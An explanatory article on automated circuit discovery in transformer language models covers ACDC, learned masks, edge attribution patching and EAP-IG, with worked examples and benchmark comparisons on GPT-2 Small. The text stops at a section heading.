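# Automated circuit discovery: ACDC, edge attribution patching and their successors

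## What a circuit is and how one is tested

Automated circuit discovery is a family of algorithms that search a neural network for the small set of connections responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers have to work backwards because nobody writes those algorithms into a language model; training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. A circuit consists of some parts of the model and the connections between them, and the hypothesis is that these produce the behaviour while the rest of the model hardly affects it.

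Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, which took a great deal of work. Circuit discovery algorithms automate the most repetitive part. Some, such as ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), remove a connection and measure the effect on the model's output. Others estimate that effect from gradients, which is much faster. Both approaches start by representing the model as a graph.

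### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer's working parts are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately.

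Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of these parts that circuit research now takes for granted. Each head and each MLP layer adds its output, a vector, to a running total, the residual stream. So the input to any component is a plain sum:

input to node i = y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁

Here y₀ is the embedding, the vector that encodes the token itself, and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. A component in the last layer can directly use the output of a component in the first layer. Because the input is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term without changing the others.

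A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph. The graph's nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges carry one node's output to a later node's input. Every node has an edge to every later node, except that heads in the same layer run in parallel and are not connected. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. With one more node for the embedding and one for the output, its graph has 11,611 edges. Researchers usually split each head's input into three: the query and key inputs, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the value input, which determines what information it takes from them. Counting separate edges into each input brings the total to 32,491, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same figure.

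### What the algorithms automate

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, describes a workflow common to several earlier circuits found by hand. A researcher picks a behaviour, writes a dataset of prompts that bring it out, and chooses a metric for how strongly the model shows it. The researcher then chooses the circuit's units, which are usually whole heads and MLP layers but can be as small as single neurons, and each token position can have its own node. Next, the researcher runs many patching experiments to discard every component and connection that the behaviour doesn't need. Most people repeat these steps with slightly different prompts or units before they are satisfied with the result.

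The algorithms automate only the patching. A researcher still has to choose the task, the metric and the units. The algorithms return only a set of edges, so the researcher must also work out what each part does. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, credit ACDC's fame less to the algorithm than to its framing of circuit discovery as a search that a machine can do, with results that can be checked against circuits found by hand.

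### The standard example

The best-known reference circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt is "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave milk to", and the right continuation is "John". One simple way to get the right answer is to list the names so far, drop any that has appeared twice, and output the one that is left.

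The metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Subtracting cancels the effect of any component that raises all names' logits equally, so the metric isolates the choice between the two people from the more general prediction that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the difference also grows when an intervention only lowers the logit of the wrong answer.

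The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Name mover heads attend from the end of the prompt to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the output. S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here Mary) make the name movers attend less to the repeated name and more to John. They rely on a signal that a name has repeated. Duplicate token heads supply this signal directly, and induction heads supply it with help from previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position.

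The remaining classes are negative and backup name mover heads. Negative name mover heads push down the logit of the name they attend to, which makes the model less confident in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads do not normally move the name, but take over when the regular name movers are disabled. When the researchers knocked out all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

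Wang and colleagues included only attention heads in this circuit, although the model fails at the task without the MLP layers after the first. To build a reference circuit at the level of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in each class to every head in the classes it feeds, then added the connections to and from the MLP layers. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph.

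### Patching one edge

The basic experiment is activation patching: replace an internal activation on the clean prompt with its value on another prompt, then see how the output changes. The clean prompt is the one about John and Mary. The other is a corrupted prompt, matched to it but changed so that the behaviour has nothing to work on, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave milk to". Now suppose someone wants to know whether S-inhibition head 8.6 matters to name mover head 9.9 through its query input. (The numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero.)

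1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every node.
2. Start a run on the clean prompt.
3. At the query input of head 9.9, take the sum of earlier outputs, remove the term that came from head 8.6, and put in the saved corrupted one. Every other node that reads from head 8.6 still receives the clean version.
4. Let the run finish and compare the logit difference with that of an untouched run.

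No name repeats in the corrupted prompt, so the substituted output contains no information about a second "Mary". If the edge matters, the logit difference drops. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on all four S-inhibition heads together, but also let the change pass through any MLP layers in between. The name movers' attention shifted from the right name towards the wrong one.

Patching a whole node is cruder than patching a single edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that every later node then receives the changed output, causing side effects as well as the effect of interest.

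A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above should be completed with a name, so a head that only detects that a name comes next produces nearly the same output on both, and patching it changes little. Other corruptions test for different components. Hanna and colleagues, for example, change only the second mention of the subject to a third name. Both original names stay in the text, and the model then gives them roughly equal probability.

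### Three ways to remove information

Patching in a corrupted value is one form of ablation, which means removing the information in a component. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a sort of constant, and removing it can break things unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation.

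They settled on mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, here ones with three unrelated names. Averaging keeps the information that is constant across the set (that a name comes next) and removes what varies (which name). Conmy and colleagues prefer the corrupted value, arguing that zeros and averages both take the model too far from states it would actually reach.

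The same circuit gets a different score under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. For an IOI circuit, researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the machinery that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that machinery as given.

### Scoring a whole circuit

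To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and ablate every edge outside the circuit at once. In Hanna and colleagues' formulation, each node receives a sum with one term per incoming edge. The term is the earlier node's output on the current run if the edge belongs to the circuit, and that node's saved output from the corrupted prompt otherwise. A circuit with every edge is therefore equivalent to running the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and a circuit with no edges is equivalent to running it on the corrupted prompt.

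Faithfulness is how closely the model keeps its behaviour under this treatment. Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so a common practice is to normalise them:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model on the metric. Conmy and colleagues report a logit difference of 3.24 for the hand-found IOI circuit and 4.11 for GPT-2 Small. If the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 3.24 / 4.11, or 0.79. That assumption is reasonable because neither John nor Mary appears in the corrupted prompt, so nothing in it favours either name. The result depends only slightly on the assumption, since a fully ablated score of 0.5 would give 0.76. Wang and colleagues had put their circuit at 87% of the model's performance,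 using mean ablation and a wider range of sentences.

The ratio can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can have a larger logit difference in favour of the correct name than the full model. The logit difference also depends on only two of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so a circuit could match the model's value exactly while giving most of its probability to an unrelated word.

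KL divergence deals with both problems by comparing the full sets of output probabilities. For each possible next token, take the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the circuit's, weight it by the model's probability, and add up the results:

KL = Σ P(token) × log( P(token) / Q(token) )

P stands for the full model and Q for the circuit. The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so overshooting and falling short both count as errors. The IOI circuit, which was found by hand, has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the model. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence also picks up a lot of variation irrelevant to the task.

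### Small and complete

The whole model is a circuit with a faithfulness score of exactly 1, but it explains nothing. A useful circuit must also be small, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that sparser circuits tend to be less faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that achieves 80% of the performance with 1% of the components than by one that achieves 90% with 10%.

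A circuit should also be complete, meaning that it includes every component that matters, even those that hurt performance. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a naive version of their circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, which fell short by 0.46. The naive circuit was still plainly the worse account of the model, because when the researchers knocked out whole classes of heads, the full model often kept working through its backup heads and the naive circuit did not.

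Whether a circuit should include the harmful parts depends on its purpose. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help with a task and for finding all those that affect it in either direction. They accept both aims as legitimate and score them separately. But for someone who wants the full algorithm behind a behaviour, a circuit without the negative heads is incomplete, even if its logit difference is good.

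Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same components from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform alike whichever subset of the circuit's components is removed. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. A greedy search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete even though it was identified with unusual care.

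More recent work often uses a check that needs less computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model intact, and computes the same normalised score as for faithfulness. If nothing important lies outside the circuit, the behaviour should vanish, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a similar pair of measures to a model designed for easier interpretation. One circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.2 for completeness, so some of the behaviour remained after the circuit was ablated.

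## Finding circuits by removing connections: ACDC and learned masks

A graph with 32,491 edges has 2^32,491 subgraphs, which is too many to score individually. ACDC instead tests one edge at a time and never restores an edge it has removed. The main alternative is to learn a mask, a set of numbers that control how much of each component or edge to keep. Gradient descent adjusts all of these numbers together.

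### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. The user supplies clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold, τ. As Conmy and colleagues define it, the algorithm runs like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every node's output.
2. Go to the output node and pick one of its incoming edges.
3. Replace what that edge carries with the saved corrupted value, leaving all earlier deletions in place, and run the model on the clean prompts.
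4. Measure the KL divergence from the full model. If it has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put the edge back.
5. After testing every edge into this node, move back to the next node and repeat, until no nodes are left.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the remaining graph has a KL divergence of 0.10. If removing an edge raises this to 0.13, ACDC deletes the edge. If removing the next one raises it from 0.13 to 0.19, ACDC keeps that edge. Working backwards from the output also lets ACDC remove whole branches. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, it can't affect the output, so removing the edges into it doesn't change the KL divergence.

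A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. But τ only limits the damage from each deletion, and the damage from thousands of deletions can add up. A user who wants a circuit of a certain size or faithfulness therefore has to try several thresholds.

The order of the tests also matters, because each result depends on which edges the search has already removed. By default, Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. For induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text (such as finishing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"), they got better results by testing heads in increasing order. A head's number within its layer is only a label, so this difference came from the search, not the model.

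ACDC needs about one forward pass, or run of the model, per edge. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and each pass is slower in a bigger model. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges, about 119 times as many as GPT-2 Small. It also has about 110 times as many parameters, so a full ACDC run would take roughly 13,000 times as much computation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that even on GPT-2 Small, ACDC took 5.2 hours with 200 examples and 11.3 hours with 400, using one H100 GPU.

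Two later papers try to reduce this computation. *PAHQ* (2025) cuts ACDC's runtime by up to 80% by doing parts of the calculation at lower numerical precision, though the number of passes stays the same. *MechRL* (2026) addresses the fact that ACDC and its gradient-based rivals start from scratch for every new behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train a single agent to remove edges. The agent found faithful circuits for twelve training behaviours and also worked on new behaviours without a fresh search.

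### What ACDC found in GPT-2 Small

For their main IOI run, Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.0575 and used 50 prompts from a single sentence template. They did not split the heads' inputs into query, key and value, which left far fewer edges to test, and the run took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU. The resulting circuit had nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It missed the other 17, including the negative name movers.

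Lowering τ to 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the first value, brought back the negative heads and produced a circuit with 443 edges. The circuit also included several undocumented heads, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues call them extraneous, but comparison with the hand-found circuit doesn't show whether they are mistakes or real parts of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues missed.

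The negative heads are hard to find because of the metric. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence, it did not find them at any threshold, because deleting a negative head raises the logit difference. KL divergence does penalise the deletion, but evidently only a little, since ACDC keeps the heads only when τ is very low. Another option is to match the model's logit difference, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable, because whenever the circuit overshot the model's value, ACDC removed components that it would otherwise have kept.

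ACDC's best-known result comes from a different task, Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with a two-digit number above 17. The task metric is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. With τ = 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. That circuit has 262 edges, however, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. The result is a good first sketch of the mechanism, but it leaves a lot out.

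### The OR gate

Some of what ACDC misses follows from deleting edges one at a time. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and a network can build one from a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

Let both inputs be 1, and let ablation set an input to 0.

| State | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs present | 1 − ReLU(−1) | 1 |
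| x removed | 1 − ReLU(0) | 1 |
| x and y removed | 1 − ReLU(1) | 0 |

Suppose x and y feed an OR gate and both are 1. If ACDC tests x first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. Removing y then changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps y. The resulting circuit includes only one of the two inputs, and the order of the tests alone determines which one. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two heads feeding an OR gate, where ACDC recovered one head and dropped the other.

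They say that many easy fixes exist and that explaining real language models should come first. But real models contain similar redundancy, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, and a method that removes one component at a time can easily treat a backup as useless.

### Subnetwork probing

Learned masks came out of earlier research on probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activations to find out whether the model represents a property such as parts of speech. But the classifier may learn the task by itself. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) proposed looking instead for a part of the existing model that can already do most of the task. Its method, subnetwork probing, learns which of the model's weights to set to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

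A mask has to end up as a list of yes-or-no decisions, but gradient descent needs quantities that can change smoothly. Cao and colleagues therefore give each mask entry a random value between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution that often lands exactly on 0 or 1. Training shifts these distributions to minimise

loss = task error + λ × expected share of the mask that is not zero

The second term rewards sparsity, and a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. Cao and colleagues tried the method on BERT, an earlier language model. On dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which) it scored 86.9, against 76.7 for a standard probe. When they replaced BERT's weights, including word embeddings, with random ones, the score fell to 39.8, slightly below the standard probe's 42.8. So the mask was mostly finding something BERT had learned.

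Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn this into a circuit discovery method:

- They dropped the linear classifier that Cao and colleagues had trained on top of the model.
- They replaced the error on labelled answers with the KL divergence from the full model, so that the mask looks for what the model does and not for what is correct.
- They made the mask blend a component's clean output with its corrupted output, where the original version had scaled weights towards zero.

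With a mask value of 0.7, for example, later components receive 70% of the clean output plus 30% of the corrupted one. At the end of training, the method rounds every value to 0 or 1. The mask covers only nodes, so the circuit includes every edge between two remaining nodes, whether or not the behaviour depends on that edge.

Training all the mask entries together removes the dependence on test order, but it still favors keeping only one input to an OR gate, because keeping both increases the sparsity penalty without making the output more accurate. In Conmy and colleagues' toy model, subnetwork probing also recovered only one input, along with several nodes that the gate does not use.

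### The 2023 comparison

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC and subnetwork probing with a third method, which ranks components by gradient-based head importance scores and keeps the highest. They treated circuit discovery as classifying each edge as inside or outside the reference circuit. Loosening a method's threshold finds more of the right edges but also lets in more wrong ones. They plotted the share of right edges found against the share of wrong edges included and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. They filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, so a method that scores below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than chance.

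The table also covers Docstring, a task in which a four-layer model names the next variable in Python documentation. It also includes two toy programs, which are tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler called tracr. One calculates the fraction of items so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list.

| Metric and ablation | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
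| KL divergence, corrupted values | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Task metric, corrupted values | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| KL divergence, zero ablation | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
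| | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Task metric, zero ablation | Toy program: fraction | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| | Toy program: reverse | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

ACDC came first on all three language tasks with KL divergence and corrupted values. Switching the metric alone, from KL divergence to the task metric, dropped it to last on IOI and Greater-Than. The well-known 68-edge circuit was found using the task metric, under which ACDC scored 0.461 across all thresholds, so it was one good run in a setting where ACDC was generally weak.

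No type of ablation was best on every task either. ACDC recovered both toy programs perfectly with zero ablation, but scored 0.679 and 0.200 on them with corrupted values. On IOI, zero ablation made it much worse. This is a problem for anyone studying a new behaviour, because they have no reference circuit to show which settings work. Atkinson and Prakash call ACDC's results relatively poor, giving overall figures of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for subnetwork probing.

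The toy programs are the only tasks here with a reference circuit that is certain to be right. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably include edges that don't matter and miss some that do. For Greater-Than, they had to decide which edges to count, because if they had taken the original description literally, connections from early layers would have made up more than half the circuit. On Docstring, ACDC left out two heads from the hand-found circuit that turned out to be irrelevant to the task. It also found where in the circuit to place a head that the original researchers had added only later to improve performance. Such corrections to the reference circuit lower a method's AUC.

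Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that needs no reference circuit. They shuffled a model's weights so that it could no longer do the task, then checked whether each method could still find a "circuit" for it. Subnetwork probing and head importance scores had some success with zero ablation, and subnetwork probing had a little success even with corrupted values. These two methods are therefore somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

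### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, introduced by Bhaskar and colleagues, learns a mask over edges instead of nodes. Each edge from node j to node i gets a value z between 0 and 1, and the input to node i becomes

input to node i = Σ [ zⱼᵢ × clean output of j + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × corrupted output of j ]

with the sum running over all earlier nodes. Training minimises the KL divergence while pushing the share of deleted edges towards a target that rises as training goes on, and a final step rounds each value to 0 or 1.

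Edge masks take a lot of memory. In an ordinary transformer, every component reads the same running total, so the program only has to store that total. With edge masks, each node reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store each output separately. It was also hard to reach very small circuits with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask over nodes, which can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

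They tested Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small, using separate examples for finding circuits and for scoring them. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. When both methods kept 3.4% of the edges and had 200 examples to learn from, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 and ACDC's had 0.92. ACDC's circuit did worse than picking one of the two names at random, which would score 0.69. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, while ACDC took more than five hours. The gap in faithfulness was much smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template. Edge Pruning also recovered both toy programs perfectly.

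Bhaskar and colleagues then looked for circuits in CodeLlama-13B that evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They looked for one circuit using prompts that contained an instruction and another using prompts that contained three worked examples. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
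|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Both circuits keep less than 0.04% of the edges and come within three points of the full model on the prompts used to find them. They share 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. How that mechanism works is still mostly unknown. A thousand edges is far too many to read easily, and Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a pair of heads that seem to link each "and" or "or" to the values on either side of it.

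The method also finds different circuits from different random starting points. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2 Small from 12 starting points for each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally small and equally faithful, but a typical pair shared only 50 to 70% of the edges found in either one.

### Learned masks since 2024

Learned masks are now among the strongest methods for small models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) concludes that methods that optimise all edges jointly tend to beat heuristic ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) studied language models whose weights are mostly zero, and found that learned node masks gave much smaller circuits than selecting nodes by gradient scores at every performance level tested.

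Memory is the main obstacle to learning masks in larger models. Mueller and colleagues tested a mask method called uniform gradient sampling, which roughly matched the best gradient methods on IOI but did worse on multiple-choice questions. It needed too much memory to run on their models with 2 billion or more parameters. Mask learning has worked on a larger model, CodeLlama-13B, using 32 GPUs.

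Masks also need tuning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that learned masks avoid ACDC's dependence on test order but require other choices, including the weight on sparsity, the learning rate and the starting values. Gao and colleagues used 256 pruning runs to tune these settings for each combination of model and task, and still had to remove some leftover nodes by hand.

A faster method can provide a better initial mask. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a circuit discovery competition that started Edge Pruning from the scores of EAP-IG, a gradient method. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this raised a measure of task performance across circuit sizes from 1.85 to 2.37, and averaging in the scores of several gradient methods raised it to 2.43. The circuits did not match the full model's behaviour any more closely,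 so the improvement came from finding components that help with the task.

Other methods change what the mask covers or the objective used to train it. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises edge-based methods for stopping at whole heads and MLP layers, and learns masks at several levels of detail. DiscoGP, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* credits with the best reported performance, learns masks over both edges and individual weights. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models and explains that the training objective rewards small circuits that reproduce the model's output, and penalises a circuit if the rest of the model does well without it. In principle, this penalty handles the OR gate. If the circuit contains only y, then x is still outside it and can switch the gate on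 alone, so the rest of the model does well. The circuit must contain both inputs to avoid the penalty.

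## Finding circuits with gradients: edge attribution patching and EAP-IG

ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge, and learned masks need a long training run. Gradients give an estimate with much less compute. The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying these rates by a planned change to the activation predicts the effect of that change without running the model again.

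### From head importance to attribution patching

The head importance score in the 2023 comparison already worked this way. Michel, Levy and Neubig had devised it in 2019 to find attention heads that a model could do without. They imagined a dial on each head that scales its output down to zero, and used the gradient to measure how sensitive the model's loss is to the dial. Conmy and colleagues made three changes. They replaced the loss with a metric F, made the dial run from the clean output to the corrupted one, and added dials for the MLP layers and for each head's query, key and value. For a component C and n pairs of prompts, the score is

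importance of C = (1/n) Σ | (clean output of C − corrupted output of C) · gradient of F at C's clean output |

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. Apart from the absolute value and the order of the subtraction, this is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023 as a fast substitute for activation patching. With the absolute value, the score doesn't show whether a component helps or hurts. But because the formula takes the absolute value for each prompt before averaging, a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still gets a high score.

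### The EAP score

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Let L be the metric and e the vector that an edge carries. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the true curve of L with its tangent at the clean value:

L with the edge corrupted ≈ L on the clean prompt + (corrupted e − clean e) · ∂L/∂e

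The second term is the attribution score, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge. An edge from node u to node v carries u's output. Since v's input is a plain sum, a small change to one term affects L exactly as much as the same change to the total. The gradient is therefore the same for every edge into v:

EAP score of u → v = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · gradient of L at the input of v

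Suppose corrupting the prompt changes the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 by (−2, 1), and the gradient at the query input of name mover head 9.9 is (0.5, 0.1). The score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.9, so EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.9. The real vectors in GPT-2 Small have 768 entries, but the calculation is the same.

Three passes through the model supply everything the formula needs:

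1. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every node's corrupted output.
2. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every node's clean output.
3. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, starts from the metric on the clean prompt and gives the gradient at every node's input.

After that, scoring each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges takes one dot product. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top ones as the user wants.

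### Good rankings from poor estimates

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on Docstring. EAP's lead on two of the tasks was surprising in 2023 because it only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes exactly.

EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues patched the edges one by one and found only a weak match between the exact effects and EAP's scores (R² = 0.27). The scores were typically about twice as large as the exact effects. The worst errors came from edges that start at the embedding. When the researchers gradually moved one of these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose quickly at first, but then the curve bent downwards, away from the straight line that EAP extrapolates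 from the initial slope.

AUC depends only on the order of the edges, so it can be high even when the scores are wrong. On IOI, nearly all edges scored close to zero, and only six edges outside the reference circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The signs also made sense, since in Syed and colleagues' breakdown by type of head, edges from name mover heads had mostly negative scores and edges from negative name mover heads had mostly positive ones. Ranking by absolute value keeps both kinds, whereas ACDC dropped the negative heads when it maximised the logit difference. Edges from heads earlier in the mechanism, including the S-inhibition heads, had scores centred near zero, so they are easier to miss.

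Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results on Docstring than EAP alone. Syed and colleagues therefore recommended pruning edges with EAP first, then refining the resulting circuit with ACDC.

### Zero gradients

EAP measures the metric's slope only at the clean prompt. If the metric is flat there, the score is zero, no matter how much the metric would change closer to the corrupted value.

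KL divergence is the extreme case because its gradient is zero on a clean run. The divergence itself is zero there, its lowest possible value, and a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum. Plain EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero. It needs a task metric such as the logit difference, and so can't use KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC.

Hanna and colleagues noticed that researchers had already solved this problem elsewhere. Methods for finding which input words or pixels matter to a model's output had used almost the same formula as EAP, and had the same trouble with flat gradients. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, fixes it by adding up the gradients along a straight path between a baseline input and the real one. Hanna and colleagues' version for edges is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

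EAP-IG score of u → v = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) Σ gradient of L at the input of v, for k = 1 to m

For each k, the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings:

blended input = corrupted embeddings + (k/m) × (clean embeddings − corrupted embeddings)

With m = 5, the five inputs are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. With m = 1, the only input is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. KL divergence works with EAP-IG because the model's output on a blended input differs from its output on the clean prompt, so the gradient is no longer zero.

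Hanna and colleagues use m = 5 steps, which in theory makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps, but circuits found with three steps were about as faithful as those found with fifty. Hanna and colleagues suggest that few steps are enough because a clean prompt and its corrupted version are much closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because an accurate integral may not matter much. They also tried a simpler method that averages two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted one. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks, so much of the benefit seems to come from taking gradients at any point other than the clean prompt.

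### The OR gate again

A calculation on the OR gate from the previous section shows what the averaging does. The gate's output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), with both inputs at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The slope with respect to x is 1 when x + y is below 1, and 0 when it is above. EAP looks only at the clean point, where x + y = 2, so it scores both inputs 0. EAP-IG with m = 5 moves both inputs together:

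| Share of clean input | x | y | x + y | Slope for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.4, and corrupting x changes x by −1, so its score is −0.4. The input y gets the same score. EAP-IG therefore ranks both inputs well above an irrelevant edge, whereas ACDC keeps one and drops the other. The head importance score does even worse than ACDC, finding neither input in Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer.

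However, EAP correctly estimates the effect of single-edge patching here. Corrupting either input alone changes nothing, so the exact effect of each edge is 0, and EAP-IG is off by 0.4 on both. EAP-IG finds the mechanism because it changes both inputs at once, while single-edge patching changes only one at a time.

Something similar may happen in real models. Hanna and colleagues expected EAP-IG to work better because it estimated the exact effects better, but its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. Across all the edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one. But EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, and its ranking generally agreed better with exact patching among the top 50 or so edges. The order of those edges matters far more for finding a small circuit than the order of thousands of irrelevant ones.

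### Six tasks in GPT-2 Small

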